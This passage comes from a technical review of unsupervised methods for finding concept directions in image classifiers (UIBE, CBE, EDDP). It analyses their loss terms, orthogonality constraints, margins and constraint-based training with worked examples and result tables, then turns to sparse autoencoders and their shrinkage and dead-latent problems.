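The usage term sets only a lower limit. UIBE gets an upper limit by rescaling each detector's projections w·x to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the patches and using one threshold b for all detectors. By Cantelli's inequality, a detector with a positive threshold can then accept at most 1/(1 + b²) of the patches, which is half at b = 1 and a tenth at b = 3. No detector can therefore take every patch, although many can still go nearly unused.

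EDDP drops the rescaling and gives every detector its own threshold, so the collapse becomes possible again. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) add an Excessively Active Classifier Loss to prevent it. For a detector with average activity a_i and a maximum share ρ, the excess is

e_i = max(0, a_i − ρ) / (1 − ρ).

If ρ is 5% and a detector accepts 24% of the patches with full confidence, its excess is 0.19/0.95 = 0.2. A detector that accepts every patch with full confidence has an excess of 1.

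EDDP combines the excesses with the same smooth maximum it uses in the Focal Sparsity Loss. It doesn't average over detectors, as the usage term does, because a single large excess would barely change the average. If one of 512 detectors has an excess of 0.2 and the others have none, the average is only 0.0004, while the smooth maximum is 0.2.

For ResNet18 and VGG16, EDDP sets the minimum at 400 patches and the maximum at 50,000. The limits are 520 and 65,000 for EfficientNet and Inception-v3, and 920 and 75,000 for ResNet50. In a dataset of a million patches, 400 is only 0.04%, less than a quarter of the minimum that τ = 0.9 implies, so the lighthouse detector with its 500 patches would be allowed. The lower minimum also makes the maximum necessary, because if 511 detectors accepted 400 patches each, they would account for only about 20% of the million, and the last detector could accept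 all the rest.

In the same dataset, the maximum of 50,000 patches is 5% of the total, so no single detector can cover a concept that appears in 10% of the patches. Either several detectors each cover part of it, or some of it goes undetected. In both cases, each detector has low recall, however well its direction fits the concept.

Doumanoglou and colleagues chose these limits from "the statistics of the concept datasets". If those include how often each labelled concept occurs, the method uses a little information from the labels, though it otherwise learns without them. Someone who applied EDDP to medical scans with no annotations would have to guess the limits.

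### The case for perpendicular directions

UIBE handles separation with a strict rule. Every direction has length 1, and every pair is perpendicular:

w_i·w_i = 1, and w_i·w_j = 0 whenever i and j differ.

The directions are required to be perpendicular by a constraint rather than a penalty, so they stay perpendicular throughout training, whatever the other terms in the objective. Training starts from the neuron axes (the natural basis) and in effect rotates them. A layer with D dimensions can hold at most D perpendicular directions, so the constraint also limits the number of detectors to D.

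Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) defend the rule by considering how two concepts can be related.

One argument is that independent concepts, such as "car" and "red", should have perpendicular directions. If the angle were smaller, some patches accepted as "car" would also count as "red" because the two directions are close together, not because of the patches' colour, and if it were larger, being a car would count against being red.

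Many directions cannot all be much more than 90° apart from one another, even for concepts that exclude one another, such as "car" and "tree", where wider angles might be expected. The paper tested this with a packing experiment that used no images. It placed I vectors in D dimensions, with I no larger than D, and used gradient descent to make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. With more than 64 vectors, that angle was close to 90°.

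The average cosine between I unit vectors is at least −1/(I − 1), because the squared length of their sum can't be negative and equals I plus the cosines of all ordered pairs of distinct vectors. Three vectors can all be 120° apart, but 65 vectors can all be separated by the same angle only up to 90.9°, and 512 only up to 90.1°.

Concepts that tend to occur together, such as a car and its wheels, may need directions less than 90° apart, a case UIBE does not handle.

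The packing result is correct but too narrow to support the argument, because it assumes that every concept excludes every other. Only concepts in the same group, such as colours, do so, and the directions in a small group can all be more than 90° apart. "Red", "green" and "blue" could lie 120° apart in a plane perpendicular to everything else, and ten colours could be 96° apart. A rule that forces every pair of directions to be 90° apart prevents these arrangements.

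A more serious gap in the argument about independent concepts is that a concept's decoding direction need not be its encoding direction. Suppose that "car" moves an embedding along (1, 0) and "red" moves it along (0.6, 0.8). A patch with car strength a and red strength r is then at (a + 0.6r, 0.8r). Decoding along (0.8, −0.6) gives 0.8a, which depends only on the car, and decoding along (0, 1) gives 0.8r, which depends only on the colour. These two directions separate the concepts perfectly, and the angle between them is 127°. If the "car" decoding direction stays the same and the "red" one has to be perpendicular to it, the "red" one must be (0.6, 0.8). This gives r + 0.6a, so a white car with a high enough a would be detected as red.

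Independent concepts need perpendicular detectors (decoding directions) only when the network also encodes them along perpendicular directions. Each detector should be perpendicular to the encoding directions of the other concepts. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) require this in one of the two versions of EDDP, and neither version requires the detectors to be perpendicular to each other.

### Angles between supervised directions

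These objections would matter little if concept directions in real networks were perpendicular. To check this, Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) used the method of Zhou and colleagues to train 660 detectors with human labels on layers with 512 dimensions. They measured the angle between every pair of detectors, a total of 217,470 angles per network. The last row of the table, added here for comparison, was calculated for 660 random directions.

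| Directions | Mean angle | Standard deviation | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, supervised | 85.7° | 3.8° | 45.5° | 99.5° |
| VGG16BN, supervised | 88.2° | 2.8° | 57.7° | 100.0° |
| Random, 512 dimensions | 90° | 2.5° | about 79° | about 101° |

The paper treats the means as support for the view that interpretable directions should be perpendicular. They are weak support because, as the random row shows, two random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) themselves remark on this in another context. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044, which corresponds to 2.5°. The mean would therefore be near 90° even if networks had no tendency to keep concepts apart.

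The supervised directions in the table differ from random ones in ways that count against a strict rule. Both means are below 90°. The largest angles are about what chance would give, but the smallest are far smaller. Among random directions, the closest of the 217,470 pairs would typically be about 79° apart. On ResNet18 the closest pair is 45.5° apart, a cosine of 0.70. The published statistics do not identify this pair, but a whole and its part, or two labels with nearly the same meaning, are obvious candidates.

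Most pairs, then, would need only a few degrees of rotation to satisfy a strict orthogonality constraint, but closely related pairs would need much more. To make the 45.5° pair perpendicular, training would have to turn each direction by about 22°, and more if several related concepts lie close together. A 512-dimensional space can also hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so the strict rule would exclude at least 148 of the 660 supervised directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) suggest approximate orthogonality with more directions than dimensions as future work.

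### Releasing the constraint

In EDDP's ablations, Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) tested the constraint's effect by training 448 detectors on ResNet18 with and without it, then adding the Focal Sparsity Loss and the Excessively Active Classifier Loss one after the other. In the table, precision is the share of accepted patches that have the detector's label, and recall is the share of patches with the label that the detector accepts. The last column is S1 minus S2. S1 sums the IoUs of all detectors and S2 sums only the highest IoU for each label, so the difference comes entirely from detectors that repeat a label.

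| Version | Patch redundancy | Precision | Recall | S1 | S2 | S1 from repeated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 2.25 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 54.3 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Constraint released | 1.09 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 40.9 | 19.1 | 21.8 |
| Released, with focal loss | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 39.3 | 25.4 | 13.9 |
| Released, with focal loss and upper limit | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 47.1 | 29.0 | 18.1 |

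Removing the constraint without adding anything improves the properties that the objective targets. Redundancy falls to 1.09, so patches have barely more than one positive on average, and precision rises to 0.88. But the detectors become narrow, and S2 drops by more than a quarter, from 26.4 to 19.1. The constraint was evidently useful as a diversity term, whatever the merits of the original argument about independent concepts.

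The focal loss recovers most of the lost label diversity without raising S1. The upper limit then increases both scores, possibly because it stops a few broad detectors from taking patches that other detectors could use. The ablation doesn't include a version with the upper limit alone, so it can't show whether that would have been enough.

With both terms, S2 reaches 29.0, about 10% above the perpendicular version, while S1 remains 13% below it. The whole deficit in S1 comes from repeated labels, which contribute 27.9 points in the perpendicular version and 18.1 in the final one (last column). This deficit is a real loss if the repeated detectors respond to different kinds of the same thing, such as old coins and old buildings, because S2 ignores those differences. If the detectors are redundant fragments of one concept, the final version is better.

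On two other networks, the same comparison gives mixed results for S1 and consistent but modest results for S2. "Released" here means the version with both added terms.

| Network | Detectors | S1, perpendicular | S1, released | S2, perpendicular | S2, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 448 | 54.3 | 47.1 | 26.4 | 29.0 |
| EfficientNet | 1,120 | 46.9 | 28.7 | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| ResNet50 | 1,792 | 121.7 | 157.5 | 29.4 | 30.8 |

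The released version scores better on S2 for all three networks, by 10%, 11% and 5%. S1 falls by 39% on EfficientNet and rises by 29% on ResNet50. The paper gives no error bars for either score, so the 5% difference in S2 on ResNet50 could be noise.

The versions compared also differ in more than their angles. EDDP removes the rescaling of the projections along with the constraint, so each detector gains its own threshold and margin. It also applies its minimum and maximum shares in the unconstrained phase of training, while the constrained phase before it uses CBE's settings. Training length may also differ, because the standard schedule for ResNet18 has 500 passes over the data in the constrained phase and another 2,500 after the constraint is removed.

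The released versions of EDDP start from a set of directions already trained to be perpendicular, then relax the constraint. The ablation therefore shows that perpendicularity is a useful starting point and that, with the right replacement terms, moving away from it can improve label diversity. It does not show whether those terms could keep directions apart if training had never imposed the constraint.

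### Separation terms in other methods

A penalty is a milder way to separate vectors than a constraint, and its exact form determines which angles it discourages. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, use one while training a network, whereas UIBE and EDDP analyse networks that are already trained. They scale every embedding z to length 1 and add the penalty

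Ω = (1 / (B(B − 1))) Σ (z_i·z_j)^p,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different embeddings in a batch of B examples, and p is 100.

With such a large exponent, only vectors that almost coincide add much to the penalty. A pair 8° apart contributes 0.38, a pair at 18° contributes 0.007, and a pair at 45° contributes practically nothing. If p were 2, the 45° pair would contribute 0.5, and training would push every pair towards 90°. Because 100 is even, the penalty is also as large for exactly opposite embeddings as for identical ones, which is strange for a term meant to spread embeddings out.

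This penalty applies to the embeddings of individual examples, not to concept directions, so it spreads the data over the space without determining where each concept goes. Applied to directions, the same formula would remove near-copies but would not affect the closest supervised pair on ResNet18, which are 45.5° apart. That would suit related concepts better than UIBE's constraint does, but Fraser and Wielopolski did not test the penalty on directions.

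Their experiments used small autoencoders that turn the red, green and blue values of a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct the colour from those. A second term pulled examples labelled "red" towards a chosen axis, with labels for only about 83 of 96,064 training examples. In the four-dimensional model, the researchers deleted the red axis to test whether the network would lose only red. The reconstruction error rose by 0.33 for red, but also by 0.34 for cyan, the opposite colour, which the network had represented on the same axis.

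To isolate red, they trained a five-dimensional model with two further penalties that pushed all examples away from the reserved axis, while the pull on the labelled red examples brought them back towards it. Deleting the axis now raised the error for red by 0.34 and left the error for cyan unchanged. Giving a concept its own axis took labels and terms aimed at a particular direction, which an unsupervised method does not have, because spreading the embeddings out was not enough. These models are tiny and take only three input numbers, so they illustrate the difference between spreading embeddings out and isolating a concept, but give little idea of how the method would behave in a large image classifier.

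Fraser and Wielopolski also describe a "concept orthogonal loss" by Sheth and Kahou (2023), which uses labels more heavily. It applies to concept bottleneck models, networks with an intermediate layer in which each unit stands for a concept people chose in advance. The loss pushes the representations of different concepts apart and pulls examples of the same concept together. Because the labels specify which examples share a concept, this separation is much closer to label diversity than anything UIBE or EDDP can train for.

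Even in the colour models, the separation term conflicted with the other terms. Fraser and Wielopolski changed the weights of their terms during training, and in the simpler experiments they reduced the separation weight almost to zero over the second half of training. They could not find fixed weights that worked well in any of their experiments.

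## The margin term and the balancing of conflicting terms

The detectors in the two-channel example all had the same steepness, because w had length 1 and nothing else scaled the projection. UIBE makes the steepness adjustable with one more parameter, the margin M:

y = σ((w·x − b) / M).

M sets the width of the zone in which a detector gives intermediate outputs. The output rises from 0.27 to 0.73 as w·x goes from M below the threshold to M above it, and from 0.05 to 0.95 as w·x goes from about 3M below to about 3M above. Dividing both w and b by M gives the same outputs without a separate margin parameter, and the new w has length 1/M. So when the length of w is free to vary, the margin is 1/||w||.

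The margin term (Maximum Margin Loss in the original papers) is 1/M. UIBE uses a single M for all detectors, while EDDP gives each detector its own and averages 1/M over them. If this were the only term, increasing M would bring the loss toward 0 and every output toward 0.5, whatever the directions. The term becomes useful alongside the sparsity and confidence terms, which penalize intermediate outputs. A wide transition zone then gives a low total loss only if few patches fall inside it, so the terms together favour directions along which the patches form two groups with a gap between them.

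### Choosing sides without labels

Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) compare the margin term to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns from examples whose labels fix which side of the boundary they belong on. An SVM requires w·x − b to be at least 1 for every positive example and at most −1 for every negative one, and it picks the shortest w that meets these conditions. The nearest examples on each side then lie 1/||w|| from the boundary, so the shortest w gives the widest gap.

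UIBE has no labels, so training must also determine which patches each detector accepts. In this respect it most resembles maximum margin clustering, which keeps the SVM's objective but treats the labels as unknowns. *Maximum Margin Clustering for State Decomposition of Metastable Systems* (2015) points out that this problem has a trivial solution in which all the data is in one class, w is zero, and the margin is infinite. The usual remedy is to require some balance between the classes. *On the Furthest Hyperplane Problem and Maximal Margin Clustering* (2011) requires only one point on each side of the hyperplane, so a single distant outlier could give the largest margin. UIBE's usage term is a stronger balance condition than this.

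*Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM* (Zhang and Boykov, 2023) studies a similar combination of terms. Its objective favours confident class probabilities for each example and balanced classes over the whole dataset, with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. The paper proves that, for a linear classifier and a vanishingly small penalty, the best solution has the widest margin of all the balanced ones. This result is encouraging for UIBE, but the proof does not transfer directly because it assumes class probabilities that sum to 1 and a vanishingly small penalty, whereas UIBE has hundreds of separate yes/no detectors and a margin weight of 0.5.

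### The conflict with confidence

The table shows the effect of widening the margin while a detector's direction and threshold stay fixed. It uses two patches, one with a projection 2 above the threshold and one with a projection 2 below it. The confidence term is for the first patch, assuming no other detector responds to it.

| Margin M | Output, 2 above | Output, 2 below | Confidence term | Margin term 1/M |
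|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

A wider margin lowers the margin term and raises the confidence term. With UIBE's weights of 5 for confidence and 0.5 for margin, the total for the first patch is lowest at M = 0.60, where the output is 0.97. Doubling the margin weight moves the best M to 0.77 and the output to 0.93.

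The third column shows a second conflict, between wide margins and the sparsity term. Wide margins raise the outputs of the hundreds of detectors that should be off. For such a detector's output to fall to 0.0001, the level at which the background of weak outputs became tolerable in the earlier example with 512 detectors, its projection has to lie 9.2M below the threshold. UIBE's projections have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so with a threshold of 3, an average patch gets an output that low only if M is about 0.33 or less. The sparsity term probably does more than the confidence term to keep M small.

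The margin weight can also change which set of concepts has the lower loss. In the earlier example with red and white cars and planes, one set contains single concepts, such as "red" and "car", and the other contains combinations, such as "red car". With UIBE's other weights, and the best shared threshold and margin for each set, the combinations have the lower loss at a margin weight of 0.5 (3.8 per patch against 4.7). At 1.0 the two losses are about the same (6.6), and at 1.5 the single concepts have the lower loss (8.2 against 8.9).

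Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) used three margin weights in their runs without the usage term, and S1 and S2 barely changed from one weight to another. This suggests that the margin weight doesn't need careful tuning, but it is weak evidence about the term itself, because margin clustering is least reliable without a balance condition. None of the runs set the margin weight to zero, so the comparison can't show whether the term helps.

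### A UIBE training run

The network stays frozen throughout. UIBE runs Broden's training images through the network without their labels and records the patch embeddings at the last layer that still has a spatial grid. For each batch, it then goes through the following steps:

1. Project every patch embedding onto all the directions.
2. Rescale each detector's projections to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
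3. Subtract the shared threshold b, divide by the shared margin M and apply the sigmoid.
4. Add up the sparsity, confidence, usage and margin terms with weights 2, 5, 5 and 0.5.
5. Adjust the directions, b and M to lower the total.

The last step uses Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, with a fixed learning rate of 0.001 for 300 passes over the data.

The rescaling puts all the projections in the same units, so a single b and a single M can work for every detector. Undoing it afterwards gives each detector its own threshold and margin. If a detector's raw projections have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5, a shared threshold of 3 becomes 0.8 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.3, and a shared margin of 0.3 becomes 0.15. The rescaling also stops the margin term from favouring directions just because the activations vary a lot along them. EDDP drops the rescaling, so its margin term does favour high-variance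 directions, which pulls the learned directions slightly towards those that PCA would find.

An ordinary gradient step would leave the directions no longer perpendicular. UIBE avoids this by adjusting a set of free parameters, which a formula always converts into perpendicular directions of length 1. In two dimensions, one angle is enough. An angle of 0 gives the two channels, and an angle of 37° gives the "wheel" and "sky" directions from the earlier example. In 512 dimensions, a rotation has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 free parameters, about half the number of entries in the directions.

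Training starts with the neurons' own axes as directions, b = 0.5 and M = 4. With a margin this wide, even a projection three standard deviations above the mean gives an output of only 0.65. For 512 detectors, the weighted terms start at roughly 18 for sparsity, 5.4 for confidence, 0 for usage and 0.125 for margin. The margin term therefore has little effect at first, but it grows as training sharpens the sigmoid. At M = 0.33 it contributes 1.5, not far below the 2 that a second positive adds to the loss.

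CBE starts from the same directions but with M = 0.5, so an average patch initially has an output of 0.27 instead of 0.47. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2024) also changed the formulas that keep M and b positive, and found that this made training more stable.

### What starting from the neurons builds in

The objective has many local minima, and gradient descent usually ends in one near its starting point. The natural basis is a good starting point because individual neurons match human concepts far more often than randomly rotated axes do. Some of the interpretability of the final directions may therefore come from the neurons rather than the objective.

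The natural basis can't account for all of UIBE's performance, since UIBE's directions usually score well above it. But a detector that ends up labelled "bed" may have begun as a neuron that already responded to beds, with training only removing some of its other responses. Every run in the UIBE and CBE papers started from the natural basis, so we can't tell from their scores how much the original neurons contributed and how much training added. Starting from a random rotation would separate the two. If the objective found equally good directions from there, the natural basis would be just a convenient starting point, but if the scores fell sharply, it would be more accurate to describe UIBE as a method for refining existing neurons. Because the starting point is fixed, agreement between repeated runs would also be weak evidence that the directions are really in the network. EDDP has the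 same problem, since its first training stage follows CBE's procedure.

### Weights chosen with labels

UIBE's weights came mostly from intuition, though trials had shown that confidence needed more weight than sparsity. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2024) searched systematically for CBE's weights. They took 70% of Broden's training images, learned directions on 70% of those, and used the remaining 30% to score the result. In each trial, they learned a set of directions without labels, named them with Network Dissection and computed S2.

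The researchers used the first 100 trials to tune the four weights and the usage term's τ. They searched with differential evolution, which keeps a pool of settings, mixes them to create new ones, and replaces an old setting when a new one scores higher. They then tuned the weight of CBE's additional term, which ties the directions to the network's predictions. They used 60 trials on ResNet18 to find its rough size and 20 more on each of ResNet18 and VGG16BN to refine it. The tuned margin weight was 0.6 for ResNet18 and 1.0 for VGG16BN.

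CBE learns its directions without labels, but the search for its settings uses Broden's labels. How much this matters is debatable. The search uses scores only to compare settings, so 100 trials provide at most a few hundred yes/no answers. That is far too little information to specify 512 directions, but plenty to choose between broad kinds of solution. For example, Broden has labels for "red" and "car" but not for "red car", so a search on S2 will favor weights that give separate detectors for red and car, however the network represents them. The final scores came from images the search had not used, which rules out overfitting to particular images but not to Broden's set of labels.

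ResNet50 is the only network for which Doumanoglou and colleagues did no search. They reused the ResNet18 settings, although ResNet50 had learned to recognise actions in video frames instead of scenes. CBE's S2 was still well above UIBE's. This is the best evidence that someone without labels could borrow published settings, but it is only one case. The two searches also produced considerably different settings, with confidence weights of 2.8 and 6.7, so a new user would not know which to borrow.

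### Limits in place of weights

Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) argue that a weighted sum needs careful tuning for every network and dataset, and that it controls the quality of the result only indirectly. EDDP keeps just two terms in the quantity it minimises:

2.6 × Focal Sparsity Loss + 0.25 × prediction-alignment term.

The second term links the detectors to the network's predictions, as CBE's extra term did. The other terms have upper limits.

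| Term | Limit | Meaning of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.8 | An average of 0.8 bits per patch |
| Usage | 0 | Every detector reaches its minimum share |
| Excessive activity | 0 | No detector exceeds its maximum share |
| Margin | 5 (6 for Inception-v3 and ResNet50) | M is at least 0.2 (or 0.17) if all margins are equal |
| Overlap with other concepts' encoding directions (one version only) | 0.01 | A typical cosine of at most 0.01 |

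To enforce the limits, EDDP uses an augmented Lagrangian. For each limited term, let e be its current value minus its limit. The method adds

λe + (c/2)e²

to the loss, where λ is an adjustable weight called a multiplier and c is a positive constant. For an upper limit, this addition switches off once the term is comfortably below the limit.

Each update has two parts. The first is an ordinary gradient step on the directions and thresholds, with the multipliers held fixed. The second adds c times the excess e to each multiplier. If a term is under its limit, e is negative and the multiplier falls, but never below zero. In effect, this tunes the weights of the terms during a single run. Suppose the confidence term is at 1.1, its limit is 0.8, its multiplier is 2 and c is 1. The excess is 0.3, so the multiplier rises to 2.3 and the next gradient step gives the confidence term more weight. If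 the term then falls to 0.7, the multiplier drops to 2.2.

Implementations differ in how they set c. *Geometry-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) sets it for each term by dividing a small constant by the recent size of that term's violation, so that multipliers for terms in different units change at similar speeds.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case for using limits instead of a weighted sum, which cannot reach some solutions whatever the weights. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0° and 90° while keeping sin x at or below a limit such as 0.5, which gives x = 30°. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead gives 90° for every weight c below 1 and 0° for every weight above 1. Updating a multiplier without the squared term does not converge on this problem, but a version equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian finds the answer.

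They also argue that limits are easier to tune. In a classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%, none of 20 fixed weights came within a percentage point of the target. With a multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes came that close. They acknowledge that a finer grid might well have contained a suitable weight, but finding it would have taken more training runs.

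These advantages apply to some of EDDP's limits more than others. A limit on usage makes sense because a person can understand and check a requirement like "at least 400 patches per detector". Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties may be better for proxies with no clear threshold, such as confidence and margin. Nothing about concepts implies that the confidence limit should be 0.8 bits. The margin limit also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in a layer would double every margin and make a limit of 5 twice as loose, even though the next layer could undo the change by halving its weights.

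Another problem with a limit of 0 is that the multipliers for the usage and excessive-activity terms can rise but never fall under the update above, because these terms are never negative. Chance variation between batches makes this worse. In a batch of 100,000 patches, a detector that exactly meets a minimum of 0.04% accepts 40 patches on average, but it will often accept fewer by chance, which counts as a violation. The multiplier then keeps growing until the detector exceeds its minimum by enough that such shortfalls are rare.

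Convergence is not certain either. *Maximum Entropy Flow Networks* (2017), which trains neural networks by the same method, notes that the convergence guarantee depends on conditions that nobody has proved for such networks, and relies on empirical results instead. EDDP's objective is also non-convex, so its convergence has to be tested experimentally.

Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) tested how much the margin limit matters by training EDDP with limits of 4, 5 and 6. A lower limit means a wider margin.

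| Limit on 1/M | EfficientNet S1 | EfficientNet S2 | ResNet18 S1 | ResNet18 S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5 | 23.0 | 45.9 | 32.3 |
| 5 | 31.4 | 16.5 | 47.5 | 32.1 |
| 6 | 30.5 | 16.1 | 48.8 | 32.4 |

On ResNet18, the limit makes almost no difference to S2. On EfficientNet, lowering it from 5 to 4 raises S2 by 39%, compared with 11% from releasing the perpendicularity constraint. The paper's main results use 5, so they understate how well EDDP can do on EfficientNet, and an even lower limit might do better still, since 4 was the lowest value tried. The other version of EDDP shows the same jump, but the two versions share their early training stages, so this is not independent confirmation. Computing S2 requires labels, so a user without them could not have used it to find that 4 was better.

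The two remaining weights, 2.6 and 0.25, also depend on labels. CBE's search found these values for ResNet18, and EDDP uses them on all five networks.

The published scores make it hard to tell whether limits give better directions than weights. Doumanoglou and colleagues report that the augmented Lagrangian greatly stabilised training on synthetic data, but they give no figures for training with weights. On real networks, the closest comparison is between UIBE and the perpendicular sets from EDDP's ablations, which use UIBE's terms with limits. On ResNet18, S2 is 28.4 for UIBE with 512 detectors and 26.4 for the version with limits with 448, which is about the same per detector. On ResNet50, the version with limits scores much higher, with 29.4 for 1,792 detectors against 18.5 for 2,048. But EDDP's schedule for ResNet50 gives the perpendicular stage 1,300 passes over the data, compared with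 UIBE's 300, so longer training could account for much of the difference.

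## Sparse autoencoders and the errors their objective produces

UIBE and EDDP learn to detect concepts in a patch embedding, but not to reconstruct the embedding from those concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to do both, and most of its training signal comes from the reconstruction. Researchers developed SAEs mainly for language models, where each activation belongs to a token (a word or part of a word) instead of an image patch, so much of the evidence about SAE errors comes from text.

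An SAE processes an activation x in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a value for each latent j, z_j = ReLU(w_j·(x − c) − b_j), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.
2. In a TopK SAE, only the k largest values survive. In the original design, the thresholds b_j and a penalty keep most values at 0.
3. The decoder multiplies each value by that latent's own direction d_j, which has length 1, and adds up the results: x̂ = c + Σ z_j d_j.

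The offset c is the same for every input. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_j,

where the first part is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty with weight λ. TopK SAEs need only the first part.

The terms are confusing because an SAE's encoder contains decoding directions and its decoder contains encoding directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) therefore match the encoder's w_j to the directions of their concept detectors and the decoder's d_j to their signal vectors.

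SAEs commonly have 8 to 32 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions (D). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), explains that a layer may represent more than D concepts, in which case a method limited to D components, such as PCA, could not give each concept its own direction.

### What reconstruction contributes

In the two-channel example, an autoencoder can use the sky and wheel directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), as both encoder and decoder, with no offset or thresholds and λ = 1. The sky patch at (3, 4) then gives latents of 5 and 0, which rebuild it exactly, for a loss of 5. The raw channels also rebuild it exactly, but with latents of 3 and 4, for a loss of 7, so the L1 penalty favours the concept directions here.

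Reconstruction error also penalizes much of what UIBE's confidence and usage terms penalize. If the sky latent shrinks to 0.35 of its proper value, the error on the sky patch rises from 0 to 10.6. If the wheel latent is never active, the wheel patch at (4, −3) has an error of 25. A single latent with the same value on every patch can at best reconstruct the average of the two patches, (3.5, 0.5), which leaves an error of 12.5 on each.

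However, an SAE does not require each latent to be used a minimum amount. A lighthouse latent that is active on only 500 of a million patches reduces the error on those 500, and nothing in the objective pushes it to activate on others. An SAE also doesn't have to find a clear concept in every patch. The ordinary patch at (1, 1) gets latents of 1.4 and 0.2 and adds only 1.6 to the loss, whereas it had the highest loss of the three patches under UIBE's sparsity and confidence terms.

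*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) argues that the decoder's real function is to keep units from dying or duplicating one another, and that explicit loss terms can replace it. Oursland trained a single layer of 64 units on MNIST handwritten digits. Each unit's output h_j is a distance, so 0 means a perfect match. The main loss term, −log Σ exp(−h_j), is low when at least one unit matches the image. A variance term penalises units whose output barely changes from image to image, and a decorrelation term penalises correlated outputs.

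| Terms in the objective | Dead units | Sum of squared correlations | Typical correlation between two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main term only | 64 of 64 | – | – |
| Main and variance | 0 | 1,875 | 0.68 |
| Main, variance and decorrelation | 0 | 29 | 0.08 |
| Variance and decorrelation only | 0 | 28 | 0.08 |

The collapse in the first row is easy to explain. The outputs cannot be negative, so the main term is lowest when every unit outputs 0 for every image. The variance term prevents this, and the decorrelation term removes most of the remaining redundancy. (The last column is the root mean square, calculated from the published sums.)

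A linear classifier identified the digit from the 64 outputs with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a standard SAE of the same size and about 92% for the raw pixels. But the SAE was a weak baseline, because Oursland had not tuned it and half of its latents were active on a typical image.

The experiment supports the claim about collapse and redundancy, but not the claim that sparsity also emerges. Oursland counts the model as sparse because only 17 of the 64 outputs are above 0 on a typical image. But an output of 0 means a perfect match, so about 47 units match each image perfectly. The published entropy of 3.85 (using natural logarithms) is consistent with this, since an even split among 47 units would give the same value. The model also has far fewer units than MNIST has pixels, so the experiment provides little evidence about dictionaries with more directions than dimensions.

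### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes active latents too small. Suppose a patch contains sky at strength 5 and the SAE has learned exactly the right direction. The loss for a latent value z is then (5 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent is 4.5 instead of 5. Weaker concepts lose a larger share of their strength. A concept at strength 1 comes out at 0.5, and one below 0.5 comes out at 0.

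*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) found losses of up to about 25% in an L1 SAE with about 22 active latents per token, trained on the small language model Pythia 70M.

TopK removes the penalty, which eliminates this cause of shrinkage. Gated SAEs keep the penalty but split the encoder into two parts. One part determines whether a latent is active and the other computes its strength, with the penalty applied only to the first. According to Shi and colleagues, this removed the average shrinkage in the main experiments, and at many sites Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for the same reconstruction quality. Most of that gain came from better directions rather than corrected strengths. In a blind comparison, human raters found latents from the two kinds of SAE about equally interpretable.

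### Dead latents

If w_j·(x − c) is below the threshold b_j for every input, latent j is always 0. ReLU is flat below 0, so the latent's gradient is also 0 and training never reactivates it. The reconstruction objective does not prevent this as long as the other latents can reconstruct the inputs.

The usual remedy for dead latents is an auxiliary loss that trains them to reconstruct what the active ones miss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) combined this loss with an encoder that starts as a copy of the decoder. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in large SAEs. With both, only 7% died in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. Even when few latents are dead, the live ones may still be duplicates or mixtures.

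Chaudhry and colleagues call the problem feature starvation and trace it to geometry. If two directions are 10° apart, an input moves a distance of only 0.17 from one to the other, but the ideal latents change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. The closer the directions, the more abruptly the ideal latents change, and an encoder with a single linear layer and a ReLU has trouble reproducing such abrupt changes.

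One remedy gives each latent its own L1 weight and adds a penalty on the squared latents. When two directions are nearly identical, latent values of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) reconstruct almost the same vector and have the same L1 penalty, but their squares sum to 1 and 0.5. The squared penalty is therefore lower when both latents share the activation, which keeps both alive. The L1 weights probably contribute less to this, because they are highest for the least active latents.

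The table compares this method with TopK at about 32 active latents.

| Model | Dead, TopK | Dead, new method | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |

On Llama, the method saved a third of the dictionary but lost more than half of the explained variance. On Pythia, at about 16 active latents, 6.6% of its latents were dead, compared with 2.3% for TopK. The TopK SAEs in these comparisons were trained without the usual auxiliary loss, so the results do not show that the method beats TopK as it is normally trained.

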